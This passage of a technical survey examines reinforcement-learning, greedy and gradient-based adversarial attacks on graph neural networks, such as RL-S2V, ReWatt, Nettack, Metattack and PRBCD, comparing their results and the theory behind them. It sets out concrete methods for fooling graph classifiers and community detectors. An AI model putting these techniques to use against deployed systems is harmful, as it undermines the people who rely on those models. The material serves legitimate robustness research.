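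On Cora, the policy achieved 95% of the possible drop on the nodes it practised on, but 55% on new ones. Node features may explain why it did worse on new data here but not in the component-counting test. Each paper in Cora has many word features, which could help the attacker recognise particular papers and remember which edges to delete. The nodes in the random graphs all had the same feature, so the attacker had less to memorise.

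These tests cover a fairly mild form of transfer. The new random graphs came from the same generator as the practice graphs, the new target nodes belonged to the same network as the old ones, and the target classifier stayed the same. The results don't show how the policy would perform on another citation network or against a retrained GCN.

### What a single flip can test

The node-level test allowed only one deletion, so there were no later flips to plan for, and the test provides no evidence about the value of looking ahead. The same holds for the component-counting test if its budget was also one. A budget of one rules out cases such as flips b and c in the earlier example, which worked only as a pair. A classifier trained on the outcomes of past flips could learn to recognise vulnerable edges without Q-learning.

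For a single flip, a greedy method that measured every flip's effect exactly would do as well as exhaustive search. The gradient method did poorly on whole graphs because it estimated those effects from the gradient, and the estimates were inaccurate. Its results therefore don't show that greedy attacks are worse than attacks that plan ahead.

Some of the smaller differences may also be due to tuning or chance. Dai and colleagues tuned the number of structure2vec rounds for RL-S2V and the crossover and mutation rates for the genetic search, but the gradient and random methods had nothing to tune. They report one figure per setting and don't show how much results varied between training runs. Such variation matters little for a gap as large as the 26 points between RL-S2V and the gradient method on graphs of 40–50 nodes, but it could easily account for a difference of a few nodes on Cora.

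### Dropping edges during training

Dai and colleagues also tested a defence that needs little computation, which removes random edges from the graph at each step of the GCN's training. It differs from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network's hidden layers, because deleting an edge also changes the GCN's weights for neighbouring edges. Training on many incomplete versions of the graph is meant to make the model depend less on any one edge.

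The defence had a small effect. The drop in accuracy caused by RL-S2V shrank from 8.9 to 7.4 points on Citeseer, from 9.8 to 8.9 on Cora, from 7.1 to 6.6 on PubMed and from 3.2 to 2.8 on Finance. The improvements against the gradient method and the genetic search were similar, between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Dai and colleagues summarise the gain as about one percentage point. Accuracy without an attack barely changed, rising by 0.7 points on Cora and falling by up to 0.4 on the other datasets.

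Dai and colleagues call this adversarial training, but the dropped edges are random, not chosen to fool the model. They expected training on successful attacks to help more, at least in the component-counting task, but did not test this. They also give no exhaustive-search results for the defended GCN, so it is unclear whether the defence reduced the number of nodes that one deletion can affect or only made the successful deletions harder for these attacks to find.

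## Rewiring and other changes to the action, reward and learning rule

RL-S2V adds or removes one edge at a time, receives its reward at the end, and learns by Q-learning. ReWatt, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead moves edges, receives a reward or penalty after every move, and trains a policy directly. It targets a whole-graph classifier, a three-layer GCN with a maximum readout, and the attacker sees only predicted labels.

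### Moving one end of an edge

In each ReWatt action, the attacker removes the edge between $v_1$ and $v_2$ and adds one between $v_1$ and a third node, $v_3$, which must be exactly two steps from $v_1$ in the current graph. One rewiring therefore equals two edge flips. The budget is $K$ rewirings, where $K$ is either a fixed number or a share $p$ of the graph's edges. An average graph in REDDIT-MULTI-12K, a dataset of online discussions, has 457 edges, so $p = 3\%$ allows about 14 rewirings, or 28 flips.

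Rewiring preserves the number of edges and the total degree, but not the degree of every node. Node $v_1$ keeps its degree, but $v_2$ loses one edge and $v_3$ gains one, so comparing degrees node by node would still reveal the change. To preserve every degree, an attacker would have to swap the ends of two edges at once, for example by replacing a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b. *Reinforcement Learning for Graph Generation under a Hard Assortativity Constraint* (2026) uses ResiNet for comparison. ResiNet learns degree-preserving rewirings, but it does so to make networks more resilient.

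Ma and colleagues exclude molecules because arbitrary rewiring can make them chemically invalid. For social networks, they rely on the changes being subtle. They count an attack as successful if the predicted label changes, without checking whether the correct label has changed too.

### The effect on Laplacian eigenvalues

The argument that rewiring is subtle relies on the graph's Laplacian matrix, $L = D - A$, where $D$ has the node degrees on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues describe how well connected the graph is. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of components, and the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the algebraic connectivity, is larger when the graph is harder to split.

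For any list $x$ of node values,

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{(u,v) \in E} (x[u] - x[v])^2.$$

If $x_i$ is an eigenvector of length 1, this sum equals its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Now suppose the graph changes but the eigenvector stays fixed. Deleting an edge removes its term from the sum, and adding an edge puts in a new term. A rewiring does both, so

$$\Delta\lambda_i \approx (x_i[v_1] - x_i[v_3])^2 - (x_i[v_1] - x_i[v_2])^2.$$

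This is a first-order approximation, because the real eigenvector changes along with the graph.

When an eigenvalue is small, the squared differences across edges must be small too, so neighbours have similar eigenvector values. Nodes two steps apart usually do as well, which is why rewiring is limited to two hops. Suppose the values are 0.10 at $v_1$, 0.12 at $v_2$, 0.15 at $v_3$ and −0.20 at a distant node. Replacing the edge $v_1$–$v_2$ with $v_1$–$v_3$ changes the eigenvalue by $0.0025 - 0.0004 = 0.0021$, while adding an edge from $v_1$ to the distant node changes it by 0.09. However, some single flips change the eigenvalue less than rewiring does. For example, only deleting $v_1$–$v_2$ changes it by −0.0004.

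The approximation can also be far off in small graphs. The path a–b–c has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. If node a moves its edge from b to c, the result is another three-node path, so the eigenvalues stay the same. But the formula gives an increase of 1.5 in the second eigenvalue and a decrease of 1.5 in the third. The sum of the eigenvalues stays constant under any rewiring because it equals the total degree.

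The 2019 preprint's discussion of algebraic connectivity assumes connected graphs, but the Reddit graphs in its connectivity test had 2.6 components on average. A disconnected graph already has an algebraic connectivity of 0, so the value does not change if the graph splits further.

### A policy in three parts

ReWatt's policy gives each rewiring a probability, which is the product of three others:

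$$p(a \mid s) = p(\text{edge} \mid s) \; p(v_1 \mid \text{edge}, s) \; p(v_3 \mid v_1, \text{edge}, s).$$

The attacker samples an existing edge, which of its two ends will keep the edge, and a new partner from the nodes two steps from that end. The attacker's own GCN computes the node vectors, and a small network scores the candidates for each choice. RL-S2V would need four node choices to make the same change.

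Training uses policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log p(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards. Choices followed by a positive total become more likely, and choices followed by a negative total become less likely. The logarithm turns the product of three probabilities into a sum, so one reward trains all three parts. Nothing in this update takes a maximum over estimated values, so it avoids the overestimates that can build up in RL-S2V's targets. In return, it normally needs new attempts after each update.

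### A penalty for every step

After each rewiring, the attacker receives +1 if the predicted label has changed and $-1/K$ if it has not. The attack stops at the first success or after $K$ rewirings. Without discounting, an attack that succeeds at rewiring $M$ earns

$$1 - \frac{M - 1}{K},$$

and a failed attack earns −1. With a budget of ten, success at the first rewiring earns 1, at the fifth 0.6 and at the tenth 0.1.

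The per-step penalty shrinks as the budget grows, so a failed attack earns a total of −1 on graphs of every size. Ma and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty of −0.5. With a budget of ten, a success at the last step then earns −3.5 and a failure −5, so the reward depends far more on speed than on eventual success. On REDDIT-MULTI-12K with $p = 3\%$, the attack succeeded 31.1% of the time with the fixed penalty and 38.7% with the scaled one.

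Even with the scaled penalty, training can favour a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose one policy always succeeds at the tenth of ten rewirings, earning a total reward of 0.1. Another succeeds at the first rewiring 60% of the time and otherwise fails, earning $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average. Training would favour the second policy. With RL-S2V's single reward of ±1 at the end, it would favour the first, which would earn 1 on average while the second would still earn 0.2.

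An attacker that stops at the first success doesn't need dummy edges, but it has to query the classifier after every rewiring. The restricted black-box setting forbids those queries on the attacked graphs, so a policy trained this way could still choose rewirings there but would have no signal for when to stop.

Early stopping also affects comparisons with random attacks. On REDDIT-MULTI-12K with $p = 3\%$, random rewiring succeeded on 21.6% of graphs with the full budget, but on 9.45% when limited to the number of rewirings ReWatt used.

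### ReWatt against RL-S2V

Ma and colleagues compared ReWatt with RL-S2V on three datasets. For the two Reddit datasets, they used 90% of the graphs to train the classifier, 8% to train the attacker and 2% to test it. For IMDB-MULTI, a smaller set of film-collaboration graphs, the split was 50%, 30% and 20%. Since a rewiring counts as two flips, they allowed RL-S2V $2K$ flips. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the number of graphs in brackets.

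| Dataset | Attack | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | ReWatt | 14.4 (32) | 21.6 (48) | 23.4 (52) |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | RL-S2V | 9.46 (21) | 18.5 (41) | 21.1 (47) |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | ReWatt | 8.99 (8) | 16.9 (15) | 18.0 (16) |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | RL-S2V | 4.49 (4) | 16.9 (15) | 18.0 (16) |
| IMDB-MULTI | ReWatt | 23.0 (69) | 23.3 (70) | 23.3 (70) |
| IMDB-MULTI | RL-S2V | 2.00 (6) | 6.00 (18) | 3.33 (10) |

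The graph counts are inferred from the percentages, which fit test sets of 222 graphs for REDDIT-MULTI-12K, 89 for REDDIT-MULTI-5K and 300 for IMDB-MULTI. The stated 2% split would give about 239 and 100 graphs for the two Reddit datasets. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, ReWatt leads by only four graphs at $K = 1$, which is weak evidence without repeated training runs, and the two attacks tie at $K = 2$ and $K = 3$. The lead of 11 graphs on REDDIT-MULTI-12K is somewhat stronger evidence, and the lead of 63 on IMDB-MULTI is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test graphs. The published version, *Graph Adversarial Attack via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2021), gives a slightly lower figure for ReWatt on IMDB-MULTI, 22.3%.

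Any rewiring is also a pair of flips, so RL-S2V could have made every one of those successful changes. Its poor result on IMDB-MULTI must therefore come from how it searched or learned. It also succeeded on fewer graphs with six flips than with four, whereas a well-trained attacker that was free to leave flips unused would do at least as well with six.

In the 2021 version, Ma and colleagues give two explanations for ReWatt's advantage. One is that most graphs are sparse, so an attacker that picks two nodes will usually add an edge, whereas rewiring balances additions and deletions. This explanation does not fit IMDB-MULTI, where the advantage is largest. Its graphs average 13 nodes and 66 edges, and 13 nodes form only 78 pairs, so two nodes picked at random would usually share an edge already.

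The other explanation is that ReWatt gives a reward after every step. At $K = 1$, however, ReWatt has only one step and its penalty of $-1/K$ is −1, so its reward is the same ±1 that RL-S2V receives. Early stopping also cannot matter with only one step, so ReWatt's large lead on IMDB-MULTI at $K = 1$ must have another cause.

The remaining differences between ReWatt and RL-S2V include the set of allowed changes, the attacker's network and the learning rule. In a graph with 13 nodes and 66 edges, ReWatt chooses from at most about 240 rewirings, while RL-S2V chooses from 3,003 pairs of different flips. Having fewer options may make learning easier, but the experiments don't isolate this effect. Isolating it would require a policy-gradient attacker with ordinary flips or a Q-learning attacker with rewirings. An attacker could also try every rewiring, since there are so few.

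Ma and colleagues tested one change to the action alone, letting $v_3$ be any node in the graph. On REDDIT-MULTI-12K with $p = 3\%$, the success rate rose from 38.7% to 42.8%. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K with $p = 1\%$, the number of successfully attacked graphs fell from about ten to five. A wider choice of nodes cannot make the best available attack worse, so the fall comes from training. It is also larger than their method's four-graph lead over RL-S2V on the same dataset.

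### What rewiring does to connectivity

A rewiring can still disconnect a graph. On the path a–b–c–d, if node b replaces its edge to a with an edge to d, a becomes isolated. If a instead replaces its edge to b with an edge to c, the graph stays connected.

Ma and colleagues counted the connected components in the REDDIT-MULTI-12K graphs that ReWatt had successfully attacked, before and after the changes. The average number rose from 2.6 to 3.02 after rewiring, and to 5.2 after the same number of edge additions and deletions. Rewiring left 20% of the graphs with more components than before, compared with 87% for additions and deletions.

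This comparison probably overstates the difference from RL-S2V. Deleting an edge creates at most one new component, and adding an edge creates none. Raising the average number of components from 2.6 to 5.2 therefore takes at least 2.6 deletions per graph on average. If RL-S2V mostly adds edges to sparse graphs, as Ma and colleagues argue, it would split them much less often.

The two attacks may also target similar nodes. In both Reddit graphs that Ma and colleagues illustrate, every rewiring involves the nodes with the most edges, and they observed a similar strategy in RL-S2V.

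### Injecting nodes instead of changing existing links

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced NIPA, a poisoning attack that adds fake nodes to a training graph to lower a node classifier's accuracy across the whole graph. NIPA is not an edge-only attack, because it adds nodes and leaves the links between existing nodes unchanged. DeepRobust includes it under the title of the published version, *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*.

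Three linked Q-functions score the choice of an injected node, then its new neighbour, then the injected node's label. This adds one stage to RL-S2V's split of the action. The version of Cora-ML used here has 2,810 nodes and seven classes. With 281 injected nodes, the split reduces about 6.1 million combined choices to 3,379 separate scores.

NIPA's reward is +1 if an action increases the error of a substitute classifier on validation nodes, and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues chose this over the change in error itself because the changes between consecutive steps may be too small for stable training. But the reward does not depend on the size of each change, so three edges that change the error by +5, −0.1 and −0.1 percentage points earn a total of −1, while three that each raise it by 0.1 points earn 3 despite doing far less damage. The attack also always adds the full number of edges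 allowed, even if the last ones reduce the error.

On Cora-ML, NIPA lowered the GCN's accuracy from 85.4% to 69.8% at the largest attack size, compared with 75.6% under random injection and 76.2% under an adapted gradient attack. NIPA still lowered accuracy to 72.1% when the fake nodes had random labels, so most of its advantage over the other attacks came from choosing the edges.

TIRBA, a July 2026 evasion attack by Lan and Yuan, injects one node to change the prediction for a single target. It trains its policy with an actor-critic method. The policy generates the new node's features, guided by the average features of the class that the target classifier ranks second. The attacker must then connect the new node to the target, and the policy chooses any further edges.

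In the main tests, the attacker could add only the one compulsory edge, so the learned edge choice had no effect and the results measure how well the policy designs features. On Cora, TIRBA raised a GCN's error rate from 19.8% to 63.8%, while the best competing injection attack reached 48.0%. On PubMed, it raised the rate from 23.7% to 88.8%, but random injection alone reached 62.8%.

### Other attacks that change only edges

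Link prediction in a dynamic graph takes a series of snapshots and predicts the edges of the next one. Li, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, let each action add one edge and delete another in every snapshot. The two edges need not share a node, so this is not rewiring in ReWatt's sense. The attacker can make up to 1,000 such changes and 5,000 queries per instance. Its reward is the drop in the predictor's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted edges that are right and the share of real edges that it finds. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign.)

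Li and colleagues set the Q-value of an action equal to its immediate reward. They reason that the order of the actions doesn't matter because any order produces the same final graph. That is true, but an action's value can still depend on which other actions are taken, as with flips b and c in the earlier three-flip example. Although the method is framed as reinforcement learning, it ignores later rewards, as a greedy edit method does.

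It nevertheless beat random changes in all nine combinations of dataset and target model. In the largest network, which records internet traffic, it lowered one model's F1 score from 0.867 to 0.765, while random changes lowered it to 0.838. An older reinforcement-learning attack did worse than random changes in six of the nine combinations. Li and colleagues traced one of its failures to a description of the graph based on ranked node degrees. This description hardly changed during the attack, so the policy kept choosing the same pair of nodes. Without sharing experience across ten instances, their own attacker did worse than random changes in four of the nine combinations.

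*Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* (Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2023) changes edges to hide a person's community from an algorithm that divides a network into communities. The attacker can delete edges between the person's node and its own community, and add edges from it to other communities. The attack succeeds if the node's new community overlaps little enough with the old one.

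The actor-critic agent receives a reward of 1 for success, minus a penalty for how much the graph and its communities have changed. Unlike ReWatt's penalty, this one depends on the effect of the changes as well as their number. Bernini and colleagues trained the agent on one small network and tested it on others. On a network of 889 Wikipedia users, with about three changes allowed, it hid 49.6% of the chosen nodes, compared with 38.6% for the best of five simpler methods.

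A later edge-only method did better without reinforcement learning. *Community Membership Hiding via Gradient-based Optimization* (Silvestri, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025) adjusts numbers that represent possible edge changes at the hidden node. The gradient moves these numbers towards changes that look promising from the network's structure, such as links to well-connected nodes outside its community. The method reruns the community detection algorithm whenever the graph changes, stops on success and restarts if it exceeds the budget. In a new test on the Wikipedia network, it hid 79.8% of the nodes, compared with 58.7% for the reinforcement-learning agent and 54.3% for random changes. On the largest network, it took an average of 24 seconds per node, compared with 128 for the agent.

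Part of that gain may come from checking the outcome rather than from the gradient. Silvestri and colleagues report that the other methods always spent the whole budget, although Bernini and colleagues describe a process that ends once the node is hidden. Under a looser definition of success, doubling the budget lowered the success rate of random changes from 91.0% to 75.3%, and the agent's from 88.8% to 85.2%. Extra changes can evidently undo a success, a problem that ReWatt's stopping rule avoids. The gradient method could also change any edge at the hidden node, while the agent could change only some. When the detection algorithm differed from the one used during the search, the gradient method no longer led consistently, and simpler methods sometimes matched or beat it on larger networks.

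Other recent edge-only attacks also don't use reinforcement learning. EvA, by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses an evolutionary search. *Blackknife* (2026) rewires graphs with several types of edge, and pairs each deletion with an addition of the same type. It trains a substitute model on the part of the graph the attacker can see, then uses that model's gradients to choose the changes. It never queries the target classifier, so it doesn't need the practice graphs on which RL-S2V collects rewards in the restricted setting.

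## How greedy methods choose edges and where they go wrong

A greedy edit method scores every allowed flip on the current graph, makes the flip with the best score, and then scores the remaining flips again on the changed graph, repeating until it has used up the budget. On Cora, three rounds take about 11 million scores, a tiny fraction of the number of possible sets of three flips. Greedy methods differ mainly in how they compute the score.

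### The gradient for each pair of nodes

Dai and colleagues compared RL-S2V with a gradient method called GradArgmax. Gradients require a continuous quantity, so GradArgmax attaches a coefficient $\alpha_{uv}$ to every pair of nodes, connected or not. The GNN then sums over all nodes, weighting each one's contribution by its coefficient. Setting $\alpha_{uv}$ to 1 for connected pairs and 0 for the rest leaves the output unchanged, but lets the attacker calculate $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \alpha_{uv}$, the rate at which the classifier's loss changes as the coefficient grows.

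A positive derivative suggests adding the edge, and a negative one suggests deleting it. GradArgmax takes the pair whose derivative has the largest absolute value. It has to skip some pairs, because an existing edge with a positive derivative cannot be added again.

GradArgmax is an evasion attack that needs white-box access. One backward pass through the classifier gives the derivatives for all node pairs, but the time and memory this takes grow with the square of the number of nodes. The Finance network has about 2.8 trillion pairs, and Dai and colleagues could run the method there only because they limited the attack to deletions near the target.

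### Exact scores on a simpler model

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, score edge flips without gradients. Their attack, Nettack, trains a substitute for the target classifier: a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between the layers. Its class scores are $\hat A^2 X W$, where $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $W$ is a single matrix of weights. The score of a flip is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct class $y$ after the flip:

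$$s(u,v) = \max_{c \neq y}\,[\hat A'^2 X W]_{t,c} - [\hat A'^2 X W]_{t,y}.$$

Here $t$ is the target node and $\hat A'$ is the normalised matrix with the edge $u$–$v$ flipped. This score is exact for the substitute with fixed weights.

The attacker can compute it quickly because a flip changes few terms. The features of node $v$ enter the target's score with the weight

$$[\hat A^2]_{tv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t \tilde d_v}} \sum_k \frac{1}{\tilde d_k},$$

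where $k$ runs over the nodes linked to both $t$ and $v$, and every node counts as linked to itself. A flip changes only the degrees of its two endpoints and the routes that pass through them. Take the path a–b–c with features 0, 0 and 3 again. Node c reaches a only through b, so its weight is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{6}$ and a has the value 0.5. Adding a–c makes every degree 3 and gives three routes, so the weight becomes $\frac{1}{3} \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{1}{3}$ and a has the value 1.

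Each round of Nettack takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the graph times the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood, for each node whose edges the attacker may change. Jin and colleagues class it as a grey-box attack because it needs the graph, the features and the training labels, but no access to the target classifier. It works for both poisoning and evasion, and it can change node features as well as edges. It rejects edge flips that would noticeably alter the distribution of node degrees.

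On Cora-ML, a GCN retrained after Nettack's changes classified 1% of the target nodes correctly, down from 90%. After a gradient attack, it classified 3% correctly. On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs without node features, it classified 6% correctly after Nettack and 41% after the gradient attack, so the choice of edges alone can make a large difference. The attacks had a generous budget of the target's degree plus two, and budgets of this size often changed the correct label in Gosch and colleagues' artificial graphs. When Nettack could change only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, the GCN still classified 67% of the Cora-ML targets correctly.

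### Gradients through training

Nettack keeps the substitute's weights fixed during the search, although in a poisoning attack each flip also affects what the model learns. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, include this effect. Their attack, known as Metattack, trains a substitute for $T$ steps and calculates how the loss after training depends on the adjacency matrix:

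$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of an edge on the predictions, as in GradArgmax. The second is its effect on the trained weights $\theta_T$, which the attacker obtains by following the derivative back through every training step. The score of a flip is

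$$S(u,v) = (1 - 2A_{uv})\, \nabla^{\text{meta}}_{uv}.$$

The factor in brackets is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so a high score always means the flip should raise the loss. The attacker makes the highest-scoring flip, retrains the substitute from new random weights and repeats the calculation. The attacker doesn't know the test nodes' labels, so the stronger version of the attack uses the substitute's predictions instead.

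Metattack is a poisoning attack on a classifier's overall accuracy, and it needs the same information as Nettack. Each flip takes time proportional to $T N^2$. On an ordinary graphics card, memory limits the attack to graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes.

Metattack raised a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5% by changing 5% of the edges, about 400. A version that left out the effect of these changes on training raised it to only 17.2%. About 80% of Metattack's flips were additions, mostly between nodes of different classes, but this pattern does not account for the damage. Random flips that only deleted edges within classes and added edges between them raised the error rate to 18.0%, even though they were chosen using the true labels of all nodes.

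The same flips do little as an evasion attack. A GCN trained on the clean graph lost hardly any accuracy on a version in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, so Metattack's results give little evidence of how a greedy method would do at RL-S2V's task. The scores may also be biased, because *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) reports that attacks based on meta-gradients spread their flips unevenly between labelled and unlabelled nodes.

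### Optimising all flips together

An attack can use gradients without being greedy. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give every possible flip $i$ a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and solve

$$\min_s f(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le m, \quad 0 \le s_i \le 1,$$

where $f$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success, such as the margin. Each step moves all the numbers along the gradient and then projects them back into the budget. If three flips have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 after a step and the budget is 2, the projection subtracts 0.1 from each. At the end, the attacker treats the numbers as probabilities, draws several random sets of flips, discards those over budget and keeps the best.

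This method also needs a number for every pair of nodes. For a citation network of 169,000 papers, the full matrix takes 115 gigabytes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) avoids storing it by using projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD), which works on a random block of pairs. After each step, PRBCD keeps the promising pairs and replaces the others with new random ones, so the memory it needs beyond the GNN's own depends on the size of the block. The paper uses it to attack single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes.

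PRBCD was originally a white-box evasion attack, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends it to poisoning. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) uses it against a defended GCN on the network of 169,000 papers, with blocks of a million node pairs, less than 0.01% of all possible pairs. The attack computes gradients through the defended model itself, so it adapts to any differentiable defence. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) applies the same kind of relaxation to whole-graph classifiers.

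Relaxation can also work without white-box access. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats the relaxed problem as a bandit problem, in which the attacker learns only from the results of its queries. The attack's regret, its total shortfall against the best fixed choice, grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{N}\,T^{3/4}$ over $T$ queries. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per query therefore takes 16 times as many queries.

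| Attack | How it picks flips | Access | Main cost | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradArgmax | One at a time, by gradient | White-box | Derivatives for all $N^2$ entries | Evasion |
| Nettack | One at a time, by exact loss of a linear substitute | Graph, features, training labels | $N$ × two-hop neighbourhood per flip and controlled node | Poisoning or evasion |
| Metattack | One at a time, by gradient through training | Graph, features, training labels | $T N^2$ per flip | Poisoning |
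| PRBCD | All together, by gradient | White-box | Memory for one block of pairs | Evasion, adaptable to poisoning |

Geisler and colleagues also built GR-BCD, a greedy counterpart to PRBCD. It works on random blocks too, but in each round it flips the node pairs with the largest gradients and rarely reverses a flip. With 10% of the edges in Cora-ML changed, GR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 62.2%, and PRBCD lowered it to 64.5%. PRBCD did more damage when they applied the same flips to PPRGo, a GNN based on personalised PageRank, whose accuracy was 70.0% under PRBCD and 72.6% under GR-BCD. Optimising the flips jointly, as PRBCD does, was therefore not consistently better than choosing them greedily.

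The choice of loss mattered more. A greedy gradient attack on all pairs left the GCN with 73.6% accuracy when it maximised cross-entropy, and 64.1% when it ignored nodes that were already misclassified. All these attacks shared one budget among many nodes, and an attack that maximises cross-entropy uses much of it on nodes that are already misclassified. An attack on a single node or graph doesn't have this problem.

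In attacks on single nodes in Cora-ML, PRBCD appeared slightly stronger than Nettack. However, PRBCD used the gradients of the real classifier, while Nettack used a substitute classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of optimising the edge flips together.

### Tiny changes and whole flips

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, and a flip changes that weight by a full 1. The path a–b–c shows how far apart the two can be. In Nettack's linear model, if the edge a–c has weight $w$, node a has the value

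$$\frac{3}{2+w}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2w}{2+w}\right).$$

At $w = 0$ the slope is 1.25, so the gradient predicts that adding the edge will raise a's value from 0.5 to 1.75. The true value is 1, so the gradient overstates the increase by a factor of 2.5. Once the edge exists, the slope is only 0.11, so the gradient predicts that deleting it will lower the value by 0.11. The true drop is 0.5, about 4.5 times as large.

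With non-linear layers, the gradient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose an edge of weight $w$ changes the loss by $\text{relu}(2w - 0.5) - 0.5w$. The slope at $w = 0$ is −0.5, so a gradient method would not add the edge, yet adding it fully ($w = 1$) raises the loss by 1. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with true changes in loss and found cases where the signs differed. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which studies attacks that make predictions less fair, proves that gradient-based changes to a graph are not guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective. Its own attack still makes one flip at a time, but scores flips without gradients.

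Exact scores remove this error only for the model the attacker scores. Nettack's scores can still be wrong for the target classifier, which has non-linear layers and different weights. Joint methods take gradients at intermediate edge weights, so they can follow the curve further, but they can lose accuracy when they turn fractions into whole flips. Geisler and colleagues advise checking how much accuracy this step loses, and they do not guarantee how close PRBCD comes to the best attack.

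### Flips that depend on each other

Rescoring the flips after each round accounts for the flips already made, but not for those still to come. So even with exact scores, a greedy method fails in the three-flip example because it starts with a and misses the pair b and c.

A joint method can recover in this example if the combined effect of two partial flips is proportional to the product of their weights. When the attacker spreads a budget of 2 evenly, each flip has weight ⅔, and raising a flip's weight reduces the lead at a rate of 0.9 for b, 0.83 for c and 0.6 for a. Further steps then shift weight from a to b and c.

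Interactions between flips can also work against the attacker. Akhondzadeh and colleagues plotted the loss for pairs of flips and found that two flips can each move the loss in one direction when made separately but in the opposite direction when made together. They report that this happens for many edges. Their evolutionary search avoids the problem by testing whole sets of flips.

### When the greedy choice is safe

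With a budget of one, greedy choice is optimal if the scores are exact for the target classifier. It is also optimal at any budget if the effects add up, so that each flip changes the objective by the same amount whatever else the attacker does. The attacker can then take the $m$ flips with the largest effects, provided that no other rule limits which flips it may combine. The averaging classifier from earlier meets this condition because the sign of the average depends only on the sum of the scores, and each flip at the target changes that sum by a fixed amount. Nettack's feature changes also meet it once the attacker has chosen which wrong class to aim for, because the linear model adds up the contributions of the features. Nettack's edge flips don't meet it, because $\hat A^2$ multiplies edges along a route and divides by degrees that the flips change.

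A weaker condition gives a partial guarantee. Let $F(S)$ be the drop in the correct class's lead after the set of flips $S$, with $F(\emptyset) = 0$. The function is monotone if extra flips never reduce it, and submodular if a flip never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one:

$$F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S) \ge F(T \cup \{e\}) - F(T) \quad \text{for } S \subseteq T,\ e \notin T.$$

Under both conditions, each greedy flip closes at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap to the best possible drop. After $m$ flips, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the best possible drop. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 75% of that drop with two flips, at least 70% with three, and at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, with any number of flips.

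This guarantee applies to the size of the drop and does not ensure a wrong prediction. If the correct class leads by 1.0 and the best two flips lower the lead by 1.2, a greedy method could lower it by only 0.9 and fail to change the prediction. In the three-flip example, it lowers the lead by only 0.7 of the possible 1.2, or 58%. This is possible because flip c lowers the lead by 0.1 on its own but by 1.1 after flip b, which violates submodularity.

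A GCN's loss is not submodular in general, because a distant edge may matter only after another flip has brought it into the target's receptive field. Sharma and colleagues prove that their objective, which measures how much the target's neighbourhood has changed, is not submodular either. In their counterexample, adding an element lowers the objective, so the objective is also not monotone.

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) gives a positive result for a related problem, in which an attacker chooses nodes and changes their features. It models each node as misclassified once the attacker's influence on it passes a threshold, and shows that the expected error rate is submodular under a mild assumption about how the thresholds are distributed. The result covers the average over possible thresholds, not the attack on one particular classifier.

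Geisler and colleagues prove that, when many targets share a budget, attacking those with the smallest margins first is optimal under two assumptions. The targets' receptive fields must not overlap, and the number of flips a target needs must depend only on its margin and increase with it. The proof covers only the order of the targets, not which edges to flip for each one. For the 22.9% of nodes in Cora-ML with the smallest margins, one flip each was enough to change a two-layer GCN's prediction, so an exact greedy method would succeed on any one of them attacked alone.

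None of these results gives a guarantee for several edge flips against an ordinary GNN. A greedy attack may still work well on a particular graph, but measuring how much it misses requires comparing it with a stronger search or an exact verifier.

### The greedy choice in Q-learning

RL-S2V is greedy only in the reinforcement-learning sense. It takes the highest-scoring action at each step, but the score estimates the final outcome. With exact Q-values, that action is always a correct choice, however strongly the flips interact. When only one flip is left, exact versions of RL-S2V and the greedy method agree if they use the same objective.

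An attacker who can see confidence scores can measure a flip's immediate effect with one query, while RL-S2V has to rely on its Q-function's learned estimate. If that estimate is poor, it can lead to a worse choice than an accurate immediate score would.

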